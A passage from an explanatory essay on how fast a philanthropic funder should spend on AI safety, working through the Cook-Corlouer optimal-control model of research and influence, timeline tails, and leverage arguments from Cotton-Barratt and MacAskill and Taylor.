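Capital M works as in the two-equation model, except that the return changes over time and spending has two parts, x for research and y for influence:

M′ = r(t)M − x − y

On its way from 20% a year towards 8.5%, the return reaches about 10% after ten years.

"Research" covers everything that would help make AGI safe if the funder had full control of it, such as technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems ready to use. "Influence" is the control the funder actually has over AI development, for example through personal contacts or legislation. Each is a stock, a single number that rises with spending and wears away over time:

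R′ = x^η · R^α − λR

I′ = y^η · I^α · c(t) − λI

The constants take different values in the two equations:

| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent η | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Stock effect α | 0 | 0.3 |
| Yearly decay λ | 3% | 25% |
| Time for half the stock to decay | 23 years | 2.8 years |

The stock effect α describes how existing work changes the amount of new work that spending produces. It is positive for influence because a funder with a good reputation finds it easier to win more trust. Doubling the stock of influence makes each year's spending 23% more productive. A negative α would mean new work gets harder as a field grows, perhaps because newcomers have more to catch up on. For research, Cook and Corlouer couldn't tell whether the positive or negative effect was stronger, so they set α to zero.

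Influence decays quickly because the AI companies that listen to the funder may lose ground to others. It also gets more expensive over time, which the model represents with c(t). Cook and Corlouer estimate that a given budget bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that this share will eventually fall to 2%. Extra money can't make up for that further 30-fold drop, because with a returns exponent of 0.2, getting 30 times as much influence from a year's spending takes 30^5, or about 24 million, times the money.

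(The published equation for influence has the wrong sign on its last term, which would make influence grow by 25% a year with no spending. The version above has the decay that they describe.)

### From preparedness to a chance of success

The next equation combines the two stocks into one number, preparedness. Cook and Corlouer call it S, but it is Y here because S already stands for the survival probability:

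Y = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity function. The weight γ, set at 0.6, is the relative importance of research, and ρ controls how well one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as ρ becomes very negative, the scarcer stock increasingly limits the result. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3 as the standard value of ρ because they think AI safety is mainly a technical problem that nobody can solve in practice without some influence over developers.

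At a value of 0.3, a funder with 100 units each of research and influence would have a preparedness of 100. Preparedness would be only 36 with 200 units of research and no influence, and 9 with 200 units of influence and no research.

An S-shaped (logistic) curve turns preparedness into the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(Y − Y₀)))

Y₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l is the steepness of the curve. One published version of the essay prints only the formula's denominator, which is always greater than 1 and so can't be a probability. The program must use the correct form, because some of its scores are as low as 0.03.

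The user sets the curve by choosing l and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year. Cook and Corlouer define three levels of difficulty this way. The last column of the table is calculated from their numbers.

| Difficulty | Chance of success now | Steepness l | Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units |
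| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units |

For scale, spending $100 million a year on research adds about four units a year to the research stock.

These chances apply only to worlds where effort can change the outcome. Suppose a funder thinks that, whatever anyone does, AGI has a 30% chance of going well and a 20% chance of going badly. Spending affects only the other 50%, so the best schedule stays the same, but following it raises the overall chance that AGI goes well by half as many percentage points.

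Finally, the program maximises the average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, with later successes discounted at d = 2% a year:

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

Money left over when AGI arrives has no value unless there is a fire alarm, which the main results leave out.

### Solving the equations

The simple model in the second section had a formula for the best plan. This one doesn't, so Cook and Corlouer use optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a system over time. The method gives each stock a price, called a *costate*. The price of money, v_M(t), is how much one extra dollar at time t would add to U. The prices of research and influence, v_R(t) and v_I(t), work the same way. A function called the Hamiltonian combines them:

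H = Q p e^(−dt) + v_M M′ + v_R R′ + v_I I′

The best plan has to satisfy three sets of conditions:

∂H/∂x = 0 and ∂H/∂y = 0

v_M′ = −∂H/∂M, v_R′ = −∂H/∂R, v_I′ = −∂H/∂I

M(T) = 0, v_R(T) = 0, v_I(T) = 0

The top line means that the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar saved are all equally valuable. The middle line describes how the value of an extra unit of money, research or influence changes over time. Without a fire alarm, the equation for money becomes v_M′ = −r·v_M, so the value of a dollar falls at the rate of return, because a dollar held earlier would have grown in the meantime. (The published equations omit the minus signs, and without them the value would rise.) The bottom line means that the funder must have spent everything by the final date T, the year 2100, when extra research or influence is worth nothing.

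These conditions match the simple model when success is linear and there is no decay, stock effect, discounting or influence. The price of research v_R(t) then equals the survival probability S(t), and the top line becomes the general solution from the second section. With an S-shaped curve, the price of research also depends on how steep the curve will be when AGI arrives. That steepness depends on how prepared the funder will be by then, which depends on the plan itself. The program therefore adjusts a trial solution until it fits both the known stocks in 2022 and the conditions in 2100.

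With an S-shaped curve, several plans can satisfy all of these conditions, and the program may stop at one that isn't the best. Cook and Corlouer ran further searches to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that the program doesn't always find the best plan.

### The nine cases

The main results combine the three levels of difficulty with three timelines, whose medians are 2030, 2040 and 2050. The table gives the average combined spending rate on research and influence for 2022–2030. The brackets show how much higher U is under the best plan than under a plan that spends 4% a year forever, split evenly between the two.

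| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.85%) | 5% (+1.55%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and the essay is inconsistent about some of them. For the hard case with a 2050 median, it gives 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places. The table here uses the rates from the passage that goes through the cases one by one. The essay also puts the improvement over the community's likely spending at 15–50% in its summary and 18–40% in its introduction. For the medium case with a 2040 median, its discussion gives an improvement of about 30%, but its table of results gives 14.9%. The bracketed figures come from that table of results.

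Research and influence each get about half of the money in every case. Spending on influence falls faster after 2030, probably because influence becomes so expensive.

The model recommends faster spending when timelines are shorter, at every level of difficulty. It recommends spending faster on a harder problem if the median AGI date is 2030, but slower if the median is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve plausibly explains this difference. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat lower part of the curve, where extra preparedness does little. If AGI is probably decades away, the funder does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part. If it is probably eight years away, there is no time to save first. When the problem is easy, the curve soon starts to level off, so there is less to gain from spending the whole fund early.

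In the baseline run for Cook and Corlouer's tests of starting money, the best plan scores 0.317. At about that level, a 15% improvement is a rise from 0.28 to 0.32, or four percentage points of (discounted) probability. Judging by the same tests, a funder would need about a third more money to get the same benefit without changing the schedule.

Cook and Corlouer also compare the best plan with spending exactly what the investments earn, which keeps the fund the same size. The best plan is usually 5–15% better. Spending only the returns still means spending an average of roughly 14% of capital a year between 2022 and 2030, as returns fall from 20% towards 8.5%. In four of the nine cases, the best plan spends less than the returns, so the fund keeps growing.

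In the hard case with a 2030 median, the best plan beats the constant-fund plan by 15% but beats the 4% plan by only 12.3%. Spending 4% a year therefore does slightly better than spending about 14%, which is odd because the best rate is 35%. An S-shaped curve could cause this, if spending very early and saving for a long time both work better than something in between. But part of the gap may come from the calculation. The program scores the 4% plan over an unlimited period and the best plan only up to 2100, which favours the 4% plan. It may also have missed an even better plan. For both reasons, Cook and Corlouer describe the improvements over the 4% plan as lower bounds.

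### Changing one input at a time

Cook and Corlouer then varied the inputs individually. They present most of the results as charts, so the directions are clearer than the sizes.

| Input | Values tried | Effect on early spending |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 0.5%, 2%, 5% | Faster with a higher rate |
| Growth of capital | 5%; 10% falling to 5%; 20% falling to 8.5% | Faster with higher growth |
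| Returns exponents for research and influence | 0.15 and 0.1; 0.3 and 0.2; 0.45 and 0.3 | Faster with higher exponents |
| Starting money | $400 million, $4 billion, $40 billion | Faster with more money |
| Stock effect α for research | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | Faster at both −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Substitutability ρ | From −10 to 1 | Faster when research and influence are very poor substitutes |

The discount-rate result matches the formula for a constant hazard, but the growth result is the opposite of what that formula implies. In the Cook–Corlouer model, a funder whose capital grows more slowly should spend a smaller share of it each year, though still more than funders were spending in 2022.

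The likely reason is that slower growth makes the funder poorer over its lifetime, so it has to save before it can reach the steep part of the curve, as a funder with less starting money does. The same effect may explain much of the result for the returns exponents, because changing an exponent changes both how fast returns diminish and how much research the money buys. The program counts money in millions of dollars, so spending $200 million a year yields 200^0.3, or 4.9, units of research at the standard exponent and 10.9 units at an exponent of 0.45. A funder with the higher exponent is effectively much richer, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of diminishing returns.

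The amount of money affects the chance of success more than the schedule does. The baseline score of 0.317 falls to 0.219 with half the money and to 0.092 with a tenth of it, and rises to 0.668 with ten times the money. An extra 10%, or $400 million, adds only 0.015. Even with a thousandth of the money, the score is 0.031 because of the research and influence that already exist.

The most puzzling result involves the stock effect for research. Early spending rises when existing research makes new research cheaper (α = 0.5), as one would expect, but it also rises when existing research makes new research more expensive (α = −0.5). The second result surprised Cook and Corlouer, who left it for later work. One possible explanation is that a negative α makes total research grow more slowly than total effort. With α = −0.5 and no decay, research is roughly proportional to accumulated effort to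 the power of two-thirds. A funder who saves up for a big push then gets less research from it, and so has less reason to save for the steep part of the curve.

If research and influence are very poor substitutes, the funder has to spend quickly to build up influence, which is scarcer at the start. If they are perfect substitutes, the funder spends nearly all the money on research, which lasts longer and has less steeply diminishing returns.

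### The fire alarm

When the optional fire alarm sounds, the funder learns that AGI is exactly T years away and can spend a fraction f of the remaining money at a constant rate until then. Nothing decays during this period, and research and influence have new returns exponents and stock effects. If z is the yearly rate of spending on research after the alarm, the research stock when AGI arrives is

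R̂ = [R^(1−α) + (1 − α) · T · z^η]^(1/(1−α))

Influence has a similar formula. Cook and Corlouer guess that the warning period would last about six months and that the funder could spend only 10% of its money in that time, because it might doubt the warning or be unable to sell its investments fast enough. They expect last-minute money to buy little research, since much of the useful work might have to happen inside a secure AI company. They therefore lower the returns exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 for research and from 0.2 to 0.1 for influence.

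Even so, a six-month alarm raised U by 36% over having no alarm, and a one-year alarm, during which the funder could spend 20% of its money, raised it by 56%. The alarm also increased the best spending rate before it sounded. This is strange, because an alarm gives unspent money an extra use. Cook and Corlouer suggested that an alarm might act like extra starting money. Yet a month later, Cook published further results that allowed for an alarm, and he expected the best spending rates to be higher without it. The two claims conflict unless the other inputs reverse the alarm's effect.

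A more basic problem, which Trammell found, is that the value of spending after the alarm depends on the unit used to measure money. The illustration below compares the research that $100 million a year buys before and after the alarm, leaving out the stock effect.

| Unit of money | Before the alarm (η = 0.3) | After the alarm (η = 0.05) | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.5 | 1% |
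| Millions of dollars | 4.0 | 1.3 | 32% |
| Billions of dollars | 0.50 | 0.89 | 178% |

A lower exponent was supposed to make last-minute research less productive. If the program counted money in billions, it would do the opposite.

Cook replied that the main results don't include a fire alarm. He added that the program counts in millions and starts with thousands of them, so a lower exponent does at least reduce returns, as he intended. For future versions, he proposed keeping the same exponent after the alarm and multiplying by a constant, so that returns would be kx^η instead of x^η. That would solve the problem, because changing the unit would then affect returns before and after the alarm equally.

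The reply answers the objection for the nine cases but not for the 36% and 56% figures, whose size depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. After what he called a quick skim, Trammell also said that the model had errors serious enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable, although he thought the general approach was largely on the right track if one funder controls the whole budget.

### What if the funder is unsure about everything?

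Each of the nine plans is the best one for a funder who knows the model's inputs, such as how hard the problem is and how fast money will grow. In November 2022 Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses the same equations but draws nearly all of the inputs at random, many times over, and searches for a plan that does well on average. Investment returns also vary randomly, so the fund can lose money. The simulation includes a fire alarm but uses the same returns exponents before and after it, which avoids the problem with units.

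The best constant spending rate was 4–6% of capital per year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best plan spent about 8% per year until then and 6% afterwards. Cook regarded these results as preliminary because he had used few samples. He also tried plans with four stages, but warned readers not to take the result too seriously.

These rates are well below most of those in the nine cases, partly because a constant rate has to apply for the whole century, including decades when it might be best to spend quite slowly. Some of the random inputs also favour saving, and the fire alarm may reduce the rates too, if Cook's expectation is right.

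The nine best plans beat the 4% plan by up to 39.3%, but 4% is already within the best range for constant rates. So a funder can get most of that improvement only if it knows which case it is in, or can at least change its spending rate over time. For a funder with no strong views about the inputs, the simulation supports a smaller change, from spending at most 3% a year to perhaps 8% a year until 2030.

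### Would faster spending really help?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had commented on the project before publication, had mixed reactions to the finished essay. Part of him thought that funders could get up to 35% more impact by accepting weaker projects until they reached the recommended spending rate, but another part thought that lowering the bar so far would clearly be a terrible idea, so something in the model must be wrong. In later discussion, he traced his worry to the possibility that extra spending could do harm, for example by giving effective altruism a reputation for wasting money, or that funders might already be supporting every project that looked worthwhile.

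The model does assume that extra projects are worse. If a funder goes from spending 4% to 12% a year on research at η = 0.3, yearly output rises by only 39%, so the added money is about a fifth as productive as the original money. But x^η never stops rising, so the model also assumes that another dollar always does some good, however fast the funder spends. This isn't a safe assumption at 35% a year, which is more than ten times the highest estimate of what funders were spending in 2022, though it is much less of a problem at 8%.

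Cook and Corlouer also point out that their model keeps the returns exponent constant, whereas funders in 2022 seemed short of both good projects and people to assess them. If grantmakers build up the supply of both, returns on later spending will diminish less steeply, which is a reason to save more than the model recommends. A better version might make returns depend on past spending, so that increasing spending slowly works better than increasing it quickly.

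Cook and Corlouer consider the treatment of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. In the model, only the funder's money produces research, but in reality universities and others also contribute. A user can approximate their contribution by letting research grow on its own, but this growth is exponential and soon becomes too large. A user can also raise the discount rate to reflect the chance that somebody else solves the problem. Cook and Corlouer suggest adding a separate term for outside research, but they didn't build it. They argue that, roughly, a funder can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that the funder's schedule doesn't matter if there is a lot.

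That argument leaves out intermediate cases, where outside research could make it better to spend either earlier or later. The medium case starts with a 10% chance of success. If outsiders raise the chance to 50%, each unit of preparedness that the funder adds is worth 2.8 times as much as it is now, so saving until then looks attractive. If they raise it to 97%, each unit is worth only a third as much as it is now, and the funder should have spent earlier.

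The model also assumes that spending can't affect the date AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer think this assumption makes little difference if AGI is near, because funders could do little to delay it, but they are less sure about longer timelines. If influence could delay AGI, the funder should spend more on influence.

### Why are its rates higher than Dickens's?

Dickens also posted his 2021 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* He guessed that the best spending rate was more likely than not higher than funders' rate at the time. Both models therefore favor faster spending, but their recommended rates are far apart.

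| Median AGI date | Dickens 2021 | Cook and Corlouer |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 years away | 5% a year | 25–35% a year |
| 28–29 years away | about 3% a year at its peak | 5–15% a year |

A small part of the gap comes from dividing Dickens's ten-year rates by ten. A fund that shrinks by the same percentage every year needs a rate of 6.7%, not 5%, to halve in a decade.

Whether a model values leftover money probably matters most, at least for short timelines. Dickens's published model does, unlike Cook and Corlouer's, and the draft of Dickens's model that left this value out gave much higher spending rates.

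The models also differ on diminishing returns. In Dickens's model, a billion dollars spent in one year achieves as much as a billion spread over ten, so the funder can wait and then catch up. In Cook and Corlouer's, a year of low spending is hard to make up for later. With η = 0.3, spending ten years' budget in a single year produces only a fifth as much research as spreading it evenly over the ten years.

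About half of the money goes to influence, which has no counterpart in Dickens's model. The rising cost of influence works like an extra discount rate, because money spent later buys less. Cook and Corlouer estimate that the influence a given budget could buy fell by about 8% a year between 2017 and 2022. In the constant-hazard formula with η = 0.2, adding 8% to the discount rate raises the spending rate by ten percentage points. Their ordinary 2% discount rate raises the spending rate further.

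The two essays don't show how much each of these differences contributes. Someone could find out by running both programs with the same timeline and returns, then changing one assumption at a time. Until then, for a funder whose money is only for AI safety, the case for Cook and Corlouer's higher rates depends on whether influence is becoming so expensive and whether the field can use the money.

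## Does the median or the tail of the timeline matter more?

Two funders can agree that AGI is most likely about seven years away and still need very different budgets, because they disagree about how much longer it might take if it doesn't arrive by then. How much this matters depends mainly on the investment return, the discount rate and the success function. With a 5% annual return, no discounting and a success function in which every unit of research is equally useful, a modest chance of a very long wait can lower the best spending rate by a third. Setting the return to zero or adding a 2% discount rate removes nearly all of the effect.

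### Three timelines with the same median

The general solution from the second section gives the shape of the best plan under linear success. To get the starting level, add up what the plan costs in today's money and set the total equal to the capital available:

initial spending rate = 1 / ∫ S(t)^(1/(1−η)) · e^(ηrt/(1−η)) dt

At η = 0.5, the initial spending rate is 1 / ∫ S(t)² e^(rt) dt. The examples below use this value instead of the usual 0.3 because it makes the formula easy to work with. The integral is the number of years the fund would last if the funder kept spending at the initial rate and earned nothing. With a constant hazard, a seven-year median and a 5% return, the integral is 6.8 years, so the funder starts by spending 14.8% of capital a year.

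The next two timelines keep the median at seven years but change the tails. In the "slow tail" timeline, the hazard has a 20% chance of being only 3% a year, in which case AGI takes 33 years on average. In the "early tail" timeline, the hazard has a 10% chance of being 50% a year, in which case AGI probably arrives within a year and a half. In each timeline, the rest of the probability has whatever hazard leaves the median unchanged. All the figures are illustrative.

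| Timeline (median seven years) | 5% return | No return | 5% return, 2% discount rate | Averaging rule, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14.8% | 19.8% | 18.8% | 27.6% |
| Slow tail | 9.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% | 27.8% |
| Early tail | 14.1% | 19.6% | 19.0% | 29.1% |

With a 5% investment return, the slow tail lowers the spending rate from 14.8% to 9.6%. A funder with a constant hazard would choose 9.6% if the median were about 9.5 years, so the slow tail has the same effect as adding two and a half years to the median. With no investment return, the slow tail lowers the spending rate by only about one percentage point.

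The early tail barely changes the spending rate, and at a 5% return it slightly lowers it. This is partly because the median is fixed, so moving 10% of the probability to the next year or two means some of the rest has to move later. It is also hard to do much about an arrival that soon, since doubling a year's spending yields only 41% more research at η = 0.5. A funder who adds the same 10% chance without adjusting anything else has a median of about six years and should start at 17.2%. A constant hazard with that median gives 18.0%, so even here the median explains nearly all of the change.

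The two tails are so different because e^(rt) keeps growing. S(t) can't be above 1, so no early year can add much more than one year to the integral, but late years have no such limit.

Under Dickens's averaging rule, by contrast, the early tail matters most, because the rule favours early dates and leaves out the investment returns that make late ones valuable. The slow tail raises the first year's spending very slightly. Dickens considered adding an investment return and a mixture of timelines, but decided that neither was worth the extra complexity. He may be right for the timelines he used, but the two additions reinforce each other. In the slow-tail example, raising the return from zero to 5% cuts the best rate nearly in half.

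The median still affects the spending rate more than the tail does over the range of dates people argue about. With a constant hazard and a 5% return, the spending rate is 29.7% for a four-year median and 4.9% for a 14-year median.

### Why a small chance of a long wait has such a large effect

Suppose 20 years have passed without AGI. In the slow-tail timeline, the probability of the slow hazard has risen from 20% to 62%, because most of the faster possibilities have been ruled out. The overall hazard rate has fallen from 10.5% a year to 6.6%, and after 40 years without AGI it would be 3.8%.

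The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) restates his result that someone unsure which constant discount rate is right should discount the very distant future at the lowest possible rate. The same applies to an uncertain hazard rate. If the event still hasn't happened after a long enough time, the lowest rate is almost certainly the true one, however unlikely it seems today. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions about timing in biology, economics and machine learning, likewise concludes that a wide spread of possible hazard rates penalizes long waits less than a single average rate would.

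In the example, there is a 4.6% chance that AGI takes more than 50 years, but the best plan sets aside 24% of today's capital for the years after that, compared with less than 0.1% under a constant hazard. It sets aside this much because a dollar invested at 5% grows to about $12 over 50 years, and at η = 0.5 returns diminish slowly enough for the funder to make good use of the larger sum. At η = 0.3, the slow tail has a smaller effect, lowering the spending rate from 12.0% to about 8.8%.

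The answer gets more fragile as returns rise. As shown in the second section, a best plan exists only if h + d is greater than ηr. When the hazard is uncertain, this condition must hold for the slowest possible hazard, however unlikely it is. At η = 0.5 with no discounting, a 3% hazard no longer meets the condition once the return reaches 6%. At a return of 8.5%, a funder facing a constant hazard should spend 11.3% a year, but a funder facing the slow tail has no best plan.

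Discounting makes the late tail matter less. With a 2% discount rate and an 8.5% return, the slow-tail timeline again has a best spending rate, 13.5%, compared with 15.3% for the constant hazard. So even a small discount rate can determine whether the funder needs to consider the late tail.

Volatile investments also weaken the case for waiting. *Why wait?* explains that uncertainty about an asset's growth acts like extra discounting for anyone averse to risk, as a research funder is when returns diminish. In this model, a fund with an average return of 5% and a yearly volatility of 20% should plan as if it earned a steady 4%. That change raises the slow-tail rate from 9.6% to 12.6%.

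### When there is no finite answer

As the second section noted, log-normal and Pareto timelines have no best plan under linear success if the return is positive and nothing is discounted, because their hazard rates keep falling towards zero. The integral in the formula is then infinite, so the formula gives an initial spending rate of zero.

*The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a donor in this position. The donor's trust keeps investing until the money can do the most good, so it never gives anything away.

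A Pareto timeline may sound exotic, but it follows from quite a natural state of ignorance. Suppose a funder believes that the hazard is constant but has only a vague idea of its value, and so puts an exponential distribution on it with a mean of k. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a machine-learning paper, reproduces a 1998 result by the biologist Peter Sozou showing that the survival curve is then hyperbolic:

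S(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is the shifted Pareto curve from the first section. Setting k to 1/7 gives a median of seven years. The funder's average guess is a hazard of 14% a year, but the funder also puts some probability on hazards very close to zero, and these make the formula fail.

The simplest fix is to require the funder to spend everything by a set date. The next table applies such a deadline to four timelines, each with a seven-year median, again with η = 0.5, a 5% return and no discounting. The log-normal timeline is the one from the first section, with σ = 1.

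| Money must be spent within | Constant hazard | Slow tail | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 14.8% | 12.6% | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| 100 years | 14.8% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 3.4% |
| 200 years | 14.8% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| No limit | 14.8% | 9.6% | no best plan | no best plan |

For the log-normal, the infinity has little practical importance at this return. The share of today's capital that the plan reserves for each year falls for about 130 years, then rises, and takes about 440 years to get back to its starting level. Any limit that a real funder might choose gives roughly 13%. For the Pareto, the share starts to rise after 33 years and passes its starting level after 114, so the choice of limit determines the answer. The limit also matters for the log-normal when the return is higher. At 8.5%, the three limits give about 10%, 8% and 1%.

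An S-shaped success function is a better fix because it corrects the assumption that caused the problem. On the log-normal curve, the chance that AGI takes more than 440 years is about 0.002%. With a linear success function, saving for that case still looks worthwhile, since the money will have grown more than three-billion-fold and will buy correspondingly more research. But if the success function levels off, money saved for those dates can't raise the overall chance of success by more than 0.002 percentage points, however much research it buys.

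Real forecasts have late tails that are heavy enough for this to matter. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance that it comes within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100. A log-normal that matches his median and early tail would give only about a 2.5% chance of more than 100 years, so even a log-normal's late tail is too thin to match his forecast. Ord sees a similar shape in the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but Ord reads his published curve as giving a 10% chance that AI still can't match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks 25 years from now.

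### What Cook and Corlouer's table can't separate

The timelines in Cook and Corlouer's main table differ in spread as well as in median. The columns are labelled with median dates, but the median alone may not explain the changes across a row. Cook and Corlouer define each timeline by two points on the curve. The values of σ and the last two columns below are calculated from those points, counting from October 2022.

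| Timeline | Points used | σ | Chance of AGI within four years | Chance of AGI after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 median | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2030 | 0.8 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 2040 median | 50% by 2040, 75% by 2060 | 1.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2050 median | 50% by 2050, 75% by 2075 | 1.0 | 2% | 14% |

If the 2040 timeline had the same σ as the 2030 one, the chance of AGI within four years would be about 3% instead of 10%, and the chance of AGI after 2100 would be 3% instead of 9%. So when the medium-difficulty rate drops from 30% a year to 12% between the first two columns, the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the later median and how much from the wider spread. The 2040 and 2050 timelines are closer in spread, which makes them a fairer comparison, and the differences there are much smaller: 12% against 10% in the medium case. (The median also changes by less in relative terms,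 from 17 years away to 27.)

The two log-normals that fit the Metaculus forecast, described in the first section, raise the same issue. Their σ values are about 1.3 and 1.6, and the chance of AGI after 2100 is 12% under one and 17% under the other.

Raising σ in a log-normal timeline makes both very early and very late dates more likely. These two changes can have opposite effects on the budget, so identifying which tail is responsible for a result requires a more flexible timeline, such as a mixture.

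### Wagers on unlikely dates

A funder may do best to plan for an AGI date it considers unlikely, because an S-shaped success function makes research much more useful in some worlds than in others. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager. They find that a funder that expects AGI soon usually shouldn't wager on a late date, but they give an example in which it should.

The example uses the 2030 timeline. The chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is only 0.1%, compared with 4% in the main table's "hard" case, and the curve relating preparedness to the chance of success has a steepness of 0.1. At the bottom of this curve, one more unit of preparedness adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success. At the middle, about 69 units further up, it adds 2.5 points, or 250 times as much. In the hard case, the same comparison gives a factor of only 6.5. The 2030 timeline gives AGI about a 14%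 chance of arriving after 2040 and a 5% chance of arriving after 2050. A 5% chance of working where effort is 250 times as productive is worth more than near-certainty of working at the bottom of the curve, so the best plan is to save.

The wager also works only if money stays useful for decades. Cook and Corlouer therefore lower the discount rate to 0.5% and set the substitutability ρ to 0.8, so that research can largely replace influence over AI developers as that influence becomes more expensive. The funder must also be able to reach the steep part of the curve. If no affordable amount of spending this century would reach it, they find that the funder should spend at a steadier rate, because the slope hardly changes near the bottom of the curve and the problem becomes similar to the linear one.

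Their example of a wager on an early date uses the 2050 timeline and medium difficulty. The chance of AGI before 2030 is about 8%, yet the funder should spend quickly. This time ρ is close to zero, so research is a poor substitute for influence. A tenfold shortage of influence cuts preparedness by 60%, however much money is available for research.

Waiting to buy influence doesn't work, because the price of influence rises so much. Buying it early doesn't help if AGI arrives late, because less than 0.1% of the influence the funder buys in 2022 is left in 2050. Influence bought now is therefore useful mainly if AGI comes early, which is also the only case where the funder can afford enough of it. Cook and Corlouer point out that this opportunity exists only now and recommend more work on whether it is real.

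These examples show what a funder can check before acting on an unlikely date. The case for waiting depends on how much more useful effort would be later and whether the fund could grow enough to take advantage of it. Hurrying makes more sense if the fund can buy something essential now that it couldn't buy later. Cook and Corlouer's guesses about influence support hurrying more than waiting, but they are rough. Tristan Cook, who estimated the inputs, says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them.

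### Weighting dates by leverage

People who work on AI safety often argue more generally that a scenario deserves attention in proportion to its probability multiplied by the leverage one has in it, meaning how much difference one can make.

The linear model can include leverage by replacing the timeline p(t) with p(t)L(t), rescaled to add up to one, where L(t) is the value of a unit of research when AGI arrives at time t. All the earlier formulas then apply to the new curve. This effectively shortens the timeline when leverage is higher on early dates and lengthens it when leverage is higher on late dates.

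Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for "AI soon", meaning within 20 years, with work for "AI later", meaning 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it. Doubling the resources then always adds the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra unit of work is worth less the more work other people will do. This gives

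value of soon work / value of later work = P × N × R

P is the probability of AI soon divided by the probability of AI later. N is the relevance of today's work to AI soon divided by its relevance to AI later. R is the total work that the later problem will receive divided by the total that the soon problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at AI soon was about three times as valuable as work aimed at AI later, even though his colleagues thought AI soon was much less likely.

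His other model assumes that work attracts more work. If the funder adds 1% to the past work on a problem, the total stays 1% higher forever, so the value of new work depends on how much each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much as the earlier one. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

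Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth was somewhere between them. His firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude. The estimates varied too much to support a stronger conclusion. In the first model, combining the lowest answers gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The estimates are also dated. "Soon" meant before about 2035, and many forecasters now think AGI by then is more likely than not. Raising that probability would favour soon work in both models.

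He also suggested why people may neglect early dates. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, then 99 times out of 100 it won't, and in hindsight the chance will look like zero. Few people want to spend 20 years on work that will probably look foolish afterwards.

A commenter on Ord's essay gave the modern argument for concentrating on short timelines, which is that fewer people are working on them, they are riskier, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. The commenter added that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines helps less if AGI comes soon.

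Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that this leaves out how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if the survivors are likely to end up under a dictatorship. Its authors, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considered three dates for fully automated AI research and development. For each one, they estimated the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, of giving power to people with good enough values, and of those people reflecting and cooperating well. Multiplying these probabilities gives a rough value for the future:

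| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows the gap a little.)

Taylor's and MacAskill's absolute numbers are far apart, but both value a future without takeover most highly if automation comes in 2035. Taylor estimates that it is worth 29% more than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. They see a greater danger of coups and hasty decisions in the early case, and a greater chance that authoritarian governments will lead AI development in the late one. Setting aside which scenario is more likely, concentrating on 2027 is justified only if someone can reduce the risk of takeover by 29–54% more in that scenario than in 2035.

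MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. They are less convinced about funders, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. They recommend that funders trying to prevent a takeover focus on dates closer to 2035, and that people trying to improve the future in other ways focus on dates closer to 2045. They hold these views loosely, and say they could easily have ranked the short timeline as the most valuable if they had made the estimates on a different day.

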